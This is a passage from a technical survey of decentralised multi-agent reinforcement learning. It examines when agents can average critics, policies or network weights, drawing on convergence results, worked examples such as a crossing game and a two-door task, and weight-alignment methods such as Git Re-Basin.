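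Under these conditions, the average squared gradient falls as 1/K over K policy updates, plus error terms. Dai and colleagues also prove convergence to the global optimum, with the gap in return falling as 1/√K plus errors. This second result assumes that an infinitely wide network of their type could represent the value functions met in training and a function comparing the states visited by the current and optimal teams. In simulations with six robots on two small path networks, the algorithm performed close to a centralised one. The theorem does not cover practical neural networks, which usually have fewer units and whose weights move further from their initial values during training.

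Partial observation also causes a problem when cars see different parts of the road, because their critics then take different inputs and no longer estimate the same function. Varela, Sardinha and Melo (2025) argue in *Networked Agents in the Dark* that averaging critic parameters fails to produce a team value in this case, and also when critics are non-linear. Their agents instead average the critics' training targets, each of which is a reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and each agent fits its own critic to the averaged targets. The agents' networks need not match, because the averaged numbers have a common meaning.

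*Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* takes a different approach to limited information.

This 2026 paper relies on agents' influence on each other fading with distance, so that each agent can ignore those far away. Its bound has two error floors, one from ignoring distant agents and one from approximating the value function.

Averaging can also disturb a critic's training. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* treats replacing each critic with an average as a blunt intervention and offers an alternative. Each agent adds a penalty to its critic's loss that grows with the difference between the critic's parameters and those of its neighbours' critics.

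### Averaging one policy across separate tasks

Proofs for averaged policies are easiest when agents cannot affect each other. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an early algorithm of this kind, which Pennesi and Paschalidis published in 2010. Each agent evaluates its policy with a local critic, and the agents' policy parameters reach consensus. The gradient of the average reward tends to zero if no agent's actions change another's transitions.

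*A Decentralized Policy Gradient Approach to Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) gives each agent its own environment and seeks one policy that maximises the sum of all returns. In every iteration, each agent averages its policy parameters with its neighbours' and adds a gradient step from its own environment. The mixing matrix is doubly stochastic, and the agents exchange no critics. The proof assumes exact gradients and a tabular policy, with one parameter for each action in each state. Under these assumptions, the squared gradient of the summed return falls as 1/K over K iterations, down to a floor that depends on the step size, the network and a term that keeps the policy random.

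Policy gradient methods can reach the global optimum for a single task with such a table, but they may not with several tasks, as Zeng and colleagues show with a five-state corridor. In a special case of their example, both agents start in the middle. In one task, going right leads to a penalty of 1 on the second step, while going left leads back to the middle. In the other task, the directions are reversed.

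With γ = 0.9, a policy that always goes left or always goes right has a summed return of −0.90, since it avoids the penalty in one task and incurs it in the other. Choosing at random gives −1.51, the worst possible value, but the gradient there is zero because the two tasks' gradients cancel. A table whose parameters all start at zero represents this random policy, so agents following exact gradients would never leave it.

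A stationary point may not be a global optimum because agents differ in how often they visit each state. At a stationary point, the agents' advantages cancel when weighted by the current policy's visits, but a global optimum requires them to cancel when weighted by the optimal policy's visits. The two conditions agree if, for every state that tasks share, the ratio of optimal to current visits is the same in those tasks. This holds when tasks differ only in their rewards and their agents start from the same distribution of states.

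Under that condition, Zeng and colleagues prove that the agents come within ε of the best summed return. The number of iterations needed grows as 1/ε² and as 1/(1 − γ)⁶, and the second factor is a trillion at γ = 0.99. In experiments, the agents learned much faster than this bound suggests. On 10-by-10 grids, agents in a ring agreed on a good policy after 1,000 episodes. However, in a test with six grids, the agents found the optimum when they started in the top right corner but not when they started in the top left.

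They also trained neural policies for simulated drones in four indoor environments, using three learning algorithms. The two sets of runs differed only in whether the drones exchanged policies. In 9 of the 12 comparisons, the shared policy flew further before a collision than the policy trained alone in the same environment, although results varied widely. The shared policy could not have outperformed a policy trained alone to its optimum in that environment, so the gain must have come from better learning within the training time. The convergence theorem does not predict this improvement.

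### Averaging copies of the whole team's policy

Ren and colleagues and Chen, Feng and colleagues both prove convergence in a shared environment for agents that average copies of the joint policy with their neighbours. Each agent's copy contains the parameters of every team member. For the nine learning cars of the traffic study, a copy would hold about 612,000 numbers instead of 68,000. When two cars average their copies, they average their two versions of car 1's parameters, their two versions of car 2's, and so on. Car 1's parameters never mix with car 2's, so the agreed policy can give every car a different role.

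In theory, this arrangement also avoids non-stationarity, because agent i's objective is the return it would get if the whole team followed its copy, and this return depends only on that copy. But to estimate the gradient, the agent needs data from a team that follows its copy. In Ren and colleagues' algorithm, agent i's data come from joint actions sampled from its copy. Unless each car on a real road had a simulator of the whole team, all the cars would have to drive by car 1's copy while car 1 collected data, then by car 2's, and so on. If every car followed its own part of its own copy, the data would match none of the copies until they agreed.

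In Ren and colleagues' method, agents take τ local steps between exchanges and share their policy parameters but not their neural critics. Each local step includes a correction, calculated from earlier messages, that counteracts drift. In the example of two agents that settled at 6.0 instead of 8, such a correction would make 8 the resting point again. Ren and colleagues prove convergence to a stationary point, up to errors from the critic, assuming that the network is fixed and connected and that agents observe the full state.

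The theorem gives an amount of communication proportional to 1/τ, but the largest step size that the proof allows is also proportional to 1/τ. An agent that takes ten times as many local steps may therefore have to make each one ten times smaller, and then it saves no communication. In an experiment with five agents in a ring and τ = 3, the algorithm achieved higher returns than four others for the same number of communication rounds. This comparison doesn't account for message size, which matters when some algorithms send critics and others send joint policies.

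In the method of Chen, Feng and colleagues, agents exchange copies of the policy together with running estimates of the team's average gradient. Their theorem covers both joint policies in a shared environment and one common policy for separate tasks. It includes a linear speed-up, but for five agents in a ring with weights of 1/3, the stated condition for the guarantee requires more than a trillion iterations.

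The published rates are not directly comparable because Chen, Feng and colleagues define the accuracy ε by the size of the gradient, while others use its square. The table uses the square throughout and omits constant factors.

| Work | What agents send | Data needed | Communication rounds | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Zhou and colleagues | Linear critics, noisy rewards | ε⁻² ln(1/ε) steps | ε⁻¹ ln(1/ε) | Stationary point; global optimum with natural gradient, both up to approximation error |
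| Dai and colleagues | Neural critics | No overall rate given | Many critic rounds for each of about 1/ε policy updates | Stationary point; global optimum under stronger assumptions on wide networks |
| Zeng and colleagues | One policy for all tasks | Exact gradients assumed | About 1/ε, down to a floor | Stationary point; global optimum if visit ratios match |
| Chen, Feng and colleagues | Policy copies, gradient estimates | ε^(−3/2)/n trajectories per agent | ε^(−3/2)/n | Stationary point |
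| Ren and colleagues | Copies of the joint policy | ε⁻³ steps | 1/(τε) | Stationary point, up to critic error |

The closest result to the case of cars averaging their policy parameters on a shared road is for homogeneous Markov games, where agents are interchangeable in a formally defined sense. According to Varela and colleagues, agents in such games can all adopt the same policy without lowering the best return they can achieve. The convergence guarantee is again asymptotic and limited to linear function approximation.

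### When every agent changes at once

The traffic study's analysis assumes that the rules of a car's surroundings stay fixed. Even if it guaranteed that each car would gain by changing its policy alone, the cars could still do worse when they change together.

Suppose two cars repeatedly meet at a crossing, and the team earns 1 if exactly one of them yields and 0 otherwise. Each currently yields with probability 0.2, so the expected reward is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. A third car now sends both the same reference policy, which is to always yield. The expected reward rises to 0.8 if only one car adopts this policy, but falls to 0 if both do.

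Partial mixing can fail in the same way. Suppose each car's only parameter is its probability of yielding, and both mix with ζ = 0.8. Both then yield with probability 0.84, and the reward drops to 0.27. Each car evaluated the reference policy correctly against its partner's old policy, but the partner's policy also changed when both cars mixed.

Small gradient steps on a common return are safer. If L limits how abruptly the gradient of the team return can change, a simultaneous step of size η raises that return by at least

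η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇J‖²

This is positive for η below 2/L if the gradients are exact. The constant L already includes the effect of the agents' changes on one another. A mixing step has no such guarantee, because it may be large and need not point in the direction of the gradient.

Agents can avoid the problem by changing one at a time. In the example, the first car adopts the reference policy and the reward rises to 0.8. The second car then evaluates the same policy against its partner's new behaviour, finds that adopting it would reduce the reward to 0, and declines. In general, the total change in team return is the sum of the changes at each turn:

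J(θ₁′, θ₂′) − J(θ₁, θ₂) = [J(θ₁′, θ₂) − J(θ₁, θ₂)] + [J(θ₁′, θ₂′) − J(θ₁′, θ₂)]

The same holds for any number of agents. If each accepts only changes that raise the team return given what earlier agents have done, the return cannot fall.

Sequential updating is slow, however, because the agents need an agreed order and each must wait for fresh data that reflects the changes made before its turn. Cars too far apart to affect each other could update in the same turn. The guarantee also requires a common reward, since with private rewards one car's gain may be another's loss. Estimation errors weaken the guarantee too.

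### The return after a single round

No theorem discussed here shows that a given round of mixing with deep networks raises return. The bounds apply to a whole run, limiting either the average or the smallest squared gradient across all iterations. Chen, Feng and colleagues, like Chen, Zhou and colleagues, state their results for parameters picked at random from the run. The return may fall in many rounds without contradicting any of these results.

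The proofs do not rely on mixing for improvement either. Doubly stochastic mixing leaves the average parameters θ̄ unchanged, so it does not change J(θ̄), and θ̄ improves only through the local gradient steps.

For an individual agent, a small mixing step changes the return by approximately

ζ ∇J(θ) · (θ̃ − θ)

which is positive only if the reference policy lies in a direction of rising return. If all agents faced the same concave J in separate copies of a task, doubly stochastic mixing could never lower their mean return, because the value of a concave function at an average is at least the average of its values. The returns of deep policies are not concave. Two good policies can have a bad one between them, so a guarantee for a single round must also limit how far the agent moves.

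## Deciding whether the agents should share a policy at all

Mixing draws agents towards a common policy. Even if the agents always reached the best common policy, separate policies could still achieve higher returns, either because the agents' environments differ or because the team needs its members to behave differently. Neither problem depends on neural networks, so we can show both with examples small enough to work out by hand.

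### The averaged environment

*Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity* studies agents that have the same states, actions and reward function but different transitions (the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another). A server does the averaging. In QAvg, the first of two algorithms, each agent updates its table of Q-values E times in its own environment and then receives the mean of all the agents' tables.

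The case E = 1 shows what the agents learn. They all start the round with the same table Q, so with full-size steps the mean of their updates is

Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ P̄(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the next states s′, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and P̄ is the mean of the agents' transition probabilities. A single agent would make exactly this update in an averaged environment with transitions P̄. The paper proves that for any finite E, with a shrinking step size, the tables converge to the optimal Q-values of the averaged environment; a larger E only slows convergence.

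However, a goal may be reachable in the averaged environment but not in any real one. Suppose two robots start at A and have to pass through B to reach a goal. For the first robot, the road from A to B is open but the road from B to the goal is blocked. For the second, the reverse is true. Trying a blocked road ends the run, so neither robot can reach the goal. In the averaged environment each road is open half the time, so a robot reaches the goal with probability 1/4. If the goal gives a reward of 1 after two steps and γ = 0.99, the expected return from setting out is 0.99² × 1/4 = 0.245. If staying at A gave a certain reward of 0.2, the best policy for the averaged environment would therefore be to set out, which gives no reward in either real environment.

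This example contradicts one of the paper's lemmas, according to which a policy's value in the averaged environment never exceeds its mean value in the real ones. A second lemma does hold and limits the difference in both directions. With rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most

γκ/(1 − γ)²

where κ adds up, over all agents, how far their transition probabilities lie from the mean in the worst state. It follows that QAvg's policy falls short of the best common policy by at most twice this amount.

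The bound is very loose. At γ = 0.99 the factor in front of κ is 9,900. If one agent reaches some next state with probability 50% and another with probability 51%, κ is already 0.02 and the bound is 198, although no return can exceed 100.

The second algorithm, PAvg, averages tables of action probabilities after each agent has taken several gradient steps. Its shortfall after T steps is at most a constant times (κ₂ + 1/√T), where κ₂ measures how much the agents' gradients differ from their mean. More training shrinks the 1/√T term towards zero but does not remove κ₂.

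In experiments, the losses were often mild. On randomly generated tasks, where each agent's transitions blended a common set with its own, QAvg's return fell by only 6%, from 35.4 to 33.3, as the agent's own share rose from 0 to 80%. On a windy grid, QAvg's return barely fell, but one version of PAvg dropped from 120 to 104. However, these returns were measured in the common environment, not in the agents' own.

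The paper also averaged neural networks for agents whose cart-poles had different pole lengths, or whose simulated robots had different leg lengths. These agents learned faster in their own environments than agents that learned alone, so mild differences in dynamics do not rule out a common policy.

### The price of one policy for everyone

A stricter standard for a common policy is the mean return that the agents would get if each followed its own optimal policy. Labbi, Mangold and colleagues (2025), in *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments*, use this standard, so their bound includes the cost of having a common policy at all. Their agents take local policy gradient steps and average through a server. The gap to the standard shrinks during training, and each agent needs less experience if there are more agents. If all agents have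 the same rewards, the guaranteed gap stops shrinking at a floor of the order of

ε/((1 − γ)³√μ)

Here ε is the largest difference between two agents' transition probabilities, summed over next states. The factor μ is less than 1 and becomes small when the policy gives the best actions very little probability. At γ = 0.99, ignoring constants, the floor is below the highest possible return only if ε is less than 0.0001.

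A version with a bonus for random actions has a better theoretical rate, but its constants are so large that, with the settings of Labbi and colleagues' experiment on a three-by-three grid, the guarantee requires more than 10^900,000 rounds. The agents in that experiment learned in a practical number of rounds.

Since these bounds are too loose to settle whether a given difference matters, an example with an exact answer is more useful. Two agents each face a left door and a right door. One door leads to a room that pays 1 on every later step, and the other leads back to the start. The paying room is on the left for the first agent and on the right for the second, and their observations do not reveal which. With γ = 0.95, the mean returns are:

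| Policy | Mean return |
|---|---|
| Both agents always choose the same door | 9.5 |
| Both choose a door at random each time | 18.1 |
| Both try left first, then right if they are back at the start | 18.5 |
| Each agent has its own policy | 19.0 |

A single environment always has an optimal policy that uses neither randomness nor memory. Labbi and colleagues prove that this is not true for a policy shared across environments with different transitions. The best memoryless policy may then have to be random, and a policy with memory may be better still. QAvg always ends with a deterministic policy, so it would get 9.5 here. In Labbi and colleagues' experiments with conflicts of this kind, agents that averaged policies learned better policies than agents that averaged Q-values.

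Choosing at random is not always a good compromise. In Zeng and colleagues' corridor, it was the worst policy because a wrong move led to a penalty, whereas choosing a wrong door wastes only one step.

If the agents differ only in their rewards, the best common policy is the one that maximises their mean reward, but it can still serve them poorly. Suppose the left door gives one agent a reward of 1 and the other −1, while the right door does the opposite. Every choice then has a mean reward of 0, although each agent could earn 1 with its own policy.

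A shared policy that ends up worse than separate ones can still be better for a long time, because n agents gather more experience than one. Suppose that an agent learning alone is c/√T below its optimum after T steps, while sharing leaves a gap of c/√(nT) plus a fixed loss B. Sharing is better while the lone agent's gap exceeds B/(1 − 1/√n), which is about 1.7B for six agents. This could explain why Zeng and colleagues' drones gained from a shared policy even though they trained in different buildings.

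### Six robots with different controls

*Collaborative Yet Personalized Policy Training* (Wang, Yang and Su, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that heterogeneity can turn a gain into a loss. Six agents each control a separate copy of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with three motorised joints, and learn to make it hop forward. The physics is the same for all six, but each agent has an action map that reorders its policy's three outputs and multiplies them by a fixed factor before they reach the robot. The same output may therefore drive the foot for one agent and the thigh for another.

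The agents learn with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how much each update changes the action probabilities. After every ten rounds of episodes, a server replaces each agent's policy and critic parameters with the average across all six agents. Wang and colleagues compared this with agents that learn alone, training each agent for 0.4 million steps and using three random seeds.

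Averaging policy parameters gave about 1.46 times the return of learning alone when three agents had one action map and three had another, but about 0.70 times when all six maps were different. These figures are calculated from ratios that Wang and colleagues report relative to a third method, which keeps the output layers private. They show the underlying returns only in a plot.

A simple calculation reproduces the harm from six different maps. Suppose the output layer should produce 0.9, −0.3 and 0 for the three joints, and the agents' networks are identical up to that layer. The six maps use all six possible orders of the joints, so if we ignore the scale factors, averaging the six output layers gives every output the value 0.2, and all three joints receive the same command. With only two maps, the averaged outputs still differ from one another, so local training has less to correct.

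The result comes from early in training. On Hopper without an action map, a PPO agent that started from scratch had a return of only 245 after 0.4 million steps, while one that started with layers from the six-map experiment reached 1,328. The lone agents were probably far from their best, so the factor of 0.70 shows that averaging slowed learning, but not how the methods would compare after full training. The exact ratios are also uncertain because the experiment used only three seeds. Wang and colleagues used the same PPO settings for every method, and other settings might suit averaging better.

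The server in this system gave all six agents the exact average each round. If agents mixed only with neighbours, an agent whose neighbours all shared its action map could avoid much of the conflict.

### Averaging under other kinds of difference

*FedGuide* (He and Joshi, 2026) tested averaging on a wider range of differences, again with a server. In most tasks, eight agents controlled simulated robots that differed in properties such as mass, friction, motor strength, rewards or goals. Each method ran with five seeds.

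Returns stayed low when PPO policies were simply averaged on a reaching task and three locomotion tasks. FedKL, which adds penalties to keep each agent's action probabilities close to those of the shared policy, did no better. When ten agents each had a different manipulation task, both methods got worse after about 30 rounds. A third method, which averages the actors and critics of agents that reuse stored experience, learned slowly at first but more steadily. It failed on one locomotion task but did best of all the methods on a harder version of Hopper.

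The largest failure occurred on a harder version of the reaching task. Plain averaging and FedKL fell to returns of around −1,000, compared with about 100 for FedGuide, in which agents keep their policies private and share models of their typical actions. As in the Hopper experiment, each agent's actions had a different fixed offset, so the same policy output moved each agent's arm differently.

The main comparison has no agents that learn alone, so these results do not show that averaging was worse than learning alone. FedGuide's agents share something else instead of policies, and its advantage could come from that. A better test is a FedGuide variant whose only difference is that the server also averages the policies every five rounds. He and Joshi measure how much returns fluctuated over the last 20 rounds, divided by the mean return. In all nine settings, this measure was 1.4 to 7 times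 as high for the variant as for FedGuide, but a lower mean return could also have raised it.

They also give a toy example with four targets, in which each of four agents starts with data from around a different target. Plain averaging led all four agents to the same target. According to the reward formula, each target gives every agent the same reward, so averaging made the agents' behaviour less varied without lowering their reward.

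### When a team needs different roles

Variety becomes valuable when agents act together. Consider again the crossing where two cars earn 1 if exactly one of them yields and 0 otherwise. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this the XOR game. If both cars follow a common policy and yield with probability α, they succeed with probability

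2α(1 − α)

which is never more than 1/2. With separate policies the cars can succeed every time, and Fu and colleagues prove that policy gradient learning can find such a pair of policies.

Averaging undoes this division of roles. Suppose each car has a single parameter, the logit z, and yields with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). With logits of +5 and −5, one car yields 99.3% of the time and the other 0.7%, so they succeed 98.7% of the time. Averaging gives both cars a logit of 0, so each yields half the time and their success rate drops to 50%.

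A smaller mixing weight may only delay the loss of the cars' separate roles. When each car moves towards the other with mixing weight ζ, the difference between their logits is multiplied by 1 − 2ζ. Each exact local gradient step of size η then multiplies the difference by at most 1 + η/8. With ζ = 0.1 and η = 0.1, the cars need at least 18 local steps per round to make up for the mixing. With fewer, their roles eventually disappear, even if they had learned them well. The consensus distance in this game measures how clearly the cars have divided the roles, so a value of zero indicates failure.

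The problem can also affect agents that average copies of the whole team's policy, as in the methods of Ren and colleagues. Suppose car 1 yields in one copy and car 2 yields in another. Both copies are optimal, but in their average each car yields half the time. In the N-player version of the game, the number of such solutions grows exponentially with N.

Individual policies can also help in more complex games. Fu and colleagues found that individual or agent-specific policies improved on a leading PPO method in many StarCraft combat and simulated football scenarios. There is also good evidence for sharing. Sharing consistently did better in Terry and colleagues' comparison, and *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) reports that it made learning more efficient on benchmarks where agents have identical observation and action spaces.

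These findings are compatible because a common policy does not force agents to act alike. Human drivers can solve the crossing problem with one rule for everyone, to give way to traffic from the right. The rule works because the two drivers see different things. A common policy is inadequate when agents with the same observations have to act differently.

### Adding the agent's identity to the input

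The usual remedy is to give the network the agent's identity as an additional input. Terry and colleagues call this agent indication and trace it to work by Foerster and colleagues in 2016 and Gupta and colleagues in 2017. At the crossing, let the first car receive the input u = 1 and the second u = −1, and let the logit be

z = wu + b

With w = 5 and b = 0, the cars have identical parameters, so averaging changes nothing. Their logits are +5 and −5, and they succeed 98.7% of the time. The limit of 1/2 therefore applies only to shared policies that receive no information distinguishing the cars.

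Learning a policy that takes the agent's identity as input can be slow with mixing, however. A common design gives each identity its own input and weights, which only that agent's experience changes. If nine cars average all their weights equally, the average keeps only a ninth of the change each car made to its own identity's weights. The cars can avoid this by leaving those weights out of the average.

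*Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity* uses a similar idea for agents in different environments. Each agent learns a short vector that describes its environment and feeds it to the network as an extra input, but does not share the weights that produce it. This raised the agents' returns in their own environments, and adapting to a new environment required learning only a new vector. In the example with two doors, such a vector would let one network choose the correct door for each agent.

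A description of an agent's role may be a more useful input than an identity number. A network that receives "on the slip road" can apply the same behaviour to any car there, whereas learning what car 7 should do does not transfer to car 10.

Memory can also separate the roles if the same agents meet repeatedly. Suppose both cars follow the rule "repeat your last action if it succeeded, otherwise choose at random". On average, they fail once before they settle into different roles, then always succeed.

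### Checks to make before any mixing

The first thing to check is whether each input and output means the same to every agent. Identical shapes are not enough, since all six Hopper agents had three outputs but their action maps differed. Agents may also order their sensors differently, use different units or signs, or rescale their observations by their own running averages. One test is to put the agents in the same state, give each the same small command and compare what happens. If the differences are known, a fixed translation can remove them. Undoing the action maps would have given all six Hopper agents the same task.

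The agents' rewards need to be compared term by term, including penalties and scale. If one agent's rewards are ten times larger than the others', so are its plain policy gradients. That agent will then dominate the average even if all the agents should behave in the same way.

For differences in dynamics, the theoretical bounds are too loose to serve as thresholds, so it is better to test policies directly. This can be done by training the agents alone for a while, then running each agent's policy in the other agents' environments. If one policy does nearly as well everywhere as the local policies, it is a good common policy. If none does, a good common policy may still exist. In the example with two doors, each agent's own policy earns the other agent nothing, but a random policy earns both of them 18.1 out of a possible 19.

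One can check whether roles are interchangeable by giving one agent's policy to the whole team and measuring the team's return in the shared environment. Swapping two agents' policies is not a substitute. The cars at the crossing would still succeed 98.7% of the time if they swapped their logits of +5 and −5, but only 1.3% of the time if both used the same logit.

If these checks pass, a good common policy probably exists. Averaging the agents' weights may still fail to produce it, for instance if their networks have the same hidden units in a different order.

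## Checking whether the networks can be averaged

Two agents can behave identically and still have weights whose average is useless, because many different sets of weights compute the same function. A network with one input, two hidden units and one output can show this. Suppose the input x is the distance a car has to move sideways to return to the middle of its lane, and the output is its steering command. Each hidden unit multiplies x by a weight and applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The output is a weighted sum of the two results.

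The first car's network has input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, −1), so it computes

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

The second car's network has the same two units in the opposite order. Its input weights are (−1, 1) and its output weights are (−1, 1), which gives

f(x) = −ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x) = x

Both cars steer correctly, but their weights all average to zero, so a car with the averaged network never steers. Even a small mixing weight weakens the steering. If the first car's weights move towards the second's with mixing weight ζ, its output becomes (1 − 2ζ)²x, which at ζ = 0.1 is only 64% of the correct command.

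This freedom to reorder hidden units is called permutation symmetry. Two hidden layers of 64 units each, a common size for policies that control simulated robots, have about 10¹⁷⁸ possible orders. Agents that start from different random weights have almost no chance of ending up with the same order.

Units can also differ in scale. A ReLU unit with input weight 1 and output weight 1 computes the same function as one with weights 10 and 0.1, but their average, with weights 5.5 and 0.55, responds three times as strongly as either. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that rescaling can make the loss between two perfect networks arbitrarily high, even after the best reordering of the last hidden layer. Its examples need very large weights, which ordinary training may never produce. Tanh units, which many robot policies use,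 can differ in sign. Flipping the signs of a unit's input and output weights doesn't change the network's output, but averaging the unit with its flipped version gives zero, and reordering the units doesn't fix this.

### Averaging weights does not mix behaviour

Even without hidden units, an average of two policies may not behave like either. Take a policy that computes a score, or logit, for each action as a weighted sum of the observation. The softmax function then makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to its logit. Averaging the weights of two such policies averages their logits exactly, and the resulting probabilities satisfy

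π_mix(a|s) ∝ π₁(a|s)^(1−ζ) · π₂(a|s)^ζ

This is a normalised geometric mean. Proofs that a small step towards another policy raises the return usually assume a mixture instead:

(1 − ζ)π₁(a|s) + ζπ₂(a|s)

An agent follows this mixture if at every step it uses its neighbour's policy with probability ζ and its own otherwise.

Suppose two drivers approach an obstacle that they can pass on either side. The first goes left 99% of the time, straight ahead 1% of the time and right once in 100,000 times. The second does the same with left and right exchanged. An equal mixture of their policies hits the obstacle 1% of the time, but the geometric mean hits it 61% of the time, because going straight ahead is the only action that neither driver makes extremely unlikely.

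The same property can be useful. When two policies choose between the same two actions, and one action is a fatal mistake that the first policy makes 10% of the time and the second once in 100,000 times, their equal mixture makes it 5% of the time but their geometric mean only 0.1%. Averaging therefore works well when the policies broadly agree and one has learned to avoid an error, but badly when they have found different solutions.

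The problem is easier to see with continuous actions. Suppose one policy avoids an obstacle by steering a metre to the left and the other by steering a metre to the right. Averaging their output layers gives a policy that steers straight into the obstacle. Reordering hidden units cannot help, because the two networks behave differently. A mixture avoids this by choosing between the two policies, but if passing the obstacle takes several steps, the agent should keep the same policy for the whole manoeuvre, because choosing again at each step could make it zigzag.

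### When the line between two networks is safe

Averaging is safe if performance stays high along the whole straight line between two networks. Researchers call this linear mode connectivity, and they call a drop along the line a barrier. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging*, define the barrier for policies as the largest value, over all ζ between 0 and 1, of

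½(J(θ₁) + J(θ₂)) − J((1 − ζ)θ₁ + ζθ₂)

If one policy is much better than the other, (1 − ζ)J(θ₁) + ζJ(θ₂) is a fairer choice for the first term. Without this change, the formula gives a positive barrier at the worse policy itself, where no averaging has taken place.

According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), networks that have linear mode connectivity usually either shared the early part of their training or had their units matched by reordering. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) examines shared early training with image classifiers. Copies of one network shared some training, then trained separately until they converged. The copies ended up linearly connected even when the shared period was quite short compared with the full training.

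Identical initial weights are often not enough to make networks compatible. *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem* (Sharma, Roy and Dziugaite, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which most large networks became compatible only after some shared training. Runs that separated at the start ended with a high barrier between them. Reinforcement learners may separate even sooner, because each one's policy also changes the data it learns from. Agents should therefore start from common parameters and begin mixing early.

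Repeated mixing can then keep the networks compatible. In *DiLoCo* (2023), copies of a language model repeatedly average their parameters during training, even when each copy has different data. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found that a final merge improved image classifiers only if the classifiers had been in occasional contact.

Agents that start from the same parameters can still become incompatible if they then learn in different ways. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) reports a sharp barrier between two language models that started from the same base model but were trained with different objectives. Its measure penalises long answers, which one model tended to write, so the true barrier may be smaller. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) proves that in narrow networks different optimisers can lead to solutions with a barrier between them. Agents that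 will mix parameters should use the same learning algorithm and optimiser unless a test shows that using different ones is harmless.

### Aligning networks that started apart

If two networks have the same units in different orders, an agent can reorder one network's units to match the other's before averaging. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) made this approach widely known. It builds on a conjecture by Entezari and colleagues that most networks trained with SGD have no barrier between them once their units are suitably reordered.

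Their fastest method compares weights, looking for the order of units that gives the largest sum of products of corresponding weights. For the two cars at the start of this section, this sum is −4 in the original order and +4 after the units are swapped, and averaging then gives the correct network. In networks with several hidden layers, the best order for one layer depends on the order of the others, and finding the best combination is computationally intractable. The method therefore improves the order one layer at a time until nothing changes, which usually takes seconds or a few minutes.

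The second method pairs units that respond similarly to the same inputs. An agent can do this without other agents' data by running the received network on its own observations. The third method searches for the order of units that gives the averaged network the lowest loss. It gave the best results but needs far more computation.

Ainsworth and colleagues were the first to align two independently trained ResNets, a common type of deep image network, and average them with no barrier. They also found that alignment works poorly early in training and gradually improves. Agents that start with different parameters may therefore have to learn for a while before they can be aligned, whereas agents that start with the same parameters should be able to average them immediately.

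An agent can reorder its network's units without changing its behaviour, so a group can choose one agent's order as a reference and have the others adopt it permanently. Sharma and colleagues cite evidence that a single reordering suits two networks throughout their training, which suggests that agents need to align only once. But this evidence covers only pairs. With three agents, matching A to B and B to C may leave A and C poorly matched. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by aligning every policy to a running average of the whole group.

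#### Variance collapse

Alignment pairs similar units, but rarely identical ones. If two paired units have activations with variance 1 and correlation ρ, their average has variance

(1 + ρ)/2

which is 0.75 for ρ = 0.5. This variance collapse can build up from layer to layer, so the deeper layers of an averaged network receive signals that are too weak. In a policy, weak signals can mean timid steering or, with softmax, actions that are too random.

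Sharma and colleagues found that alignment alone left a large gap when they merged image classifiers that came from two independently trained base models. Rescaling and shifting the merged network's activations to match those of the original networks improved accuracy considerably. The overview *Model Merging* (2026) also names mismatched activations as a reason why barriers remain after good alignment. An agent could calculate the correction from its own recent observations, but these may not include the situations the neighbour's policy leads to.

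#### Very wide networks

Recent work suggests that very wide networks may not need alignment. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) averaged independently trained image classifiers with 16 or 32 times the usual number of units per layer. Without reordering the units, the averages lost only 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points of accuracy. The weights of one network hardly respond to the features of the other, so the averaged network runs both computations side by side, each in weakened form.

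In a network with L layers of weights, the equal average then produces the mean of the two networks' logits multiplied by 2^(1−L). With three layers, the factor is 1/4. Shrinking all the logits by the same factor doesn't change which class a classifier picks, but it makes an agent that samples its actions choose more randomly. If the mean logits for two actions are 4 and 0, the agent should choose the first 98% of the time, but the averaged network reduces them to 1 and 0, so the agent chooses it only 73% of the time. Ito and colleagues correct the scale afterwards, and a policy would need the same correction. The drivers' problem would remain, because averaging logits again gives a geometric mean.

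This result probably does not apply to ordinary policy networks. The simple networks in these experiments had 8,192 units per hidden layer, compared with 64 in many robot policies. The effect also disappeared when training used little weight decay, a penalty on large weights that many reinforcement-learning programs leave out. The method in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, 2026) needs less width because it chooses the order that makes the two networks interfere least, rather than the one that makes them most similar. It then adds the parameters instead of averaging them, which avoids the shrinkage.

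All of these results on alignment, variance collapse and width come from supervised learning. Wang and colleagues come closer to reinforcement learning by studying robot policies trained to imitate recorded demonstrations. Alignment greatly reduced the barriers between these policies and nearly eliminated them on some tasks. When a server merged the policies repeatedly during training, performance declined only gradually as merging became less frequent. But the data were fixed in advance, so a bad merge could not spoil the experience a robot learned from next.

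### Tests on reinforcement-learning policies

Tan, Senanayake and Ramos (2022) ran the closest direct test in *Renaissance Robot*. They trained pairs of PPO policies on four simulated robot tasks. The two "parents" in each pair learned different versions of a task, such as walking with a stronger left or a stronger right foot. They merged the parents, with and without alignment, and trained the result on a third version. For comparison, they trained a new policy from scratch and retrained each parent. The table gives the mean reward per episode after this training.

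| Task | From scratch | Plain average | Aligned average | Better parent, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (two-link arm) | 16.64 | 15.09 | 17.05 | 16.59 |
| Walker2d (two-legged walker) | 972 | 580 | 1,521 | 1,000 |
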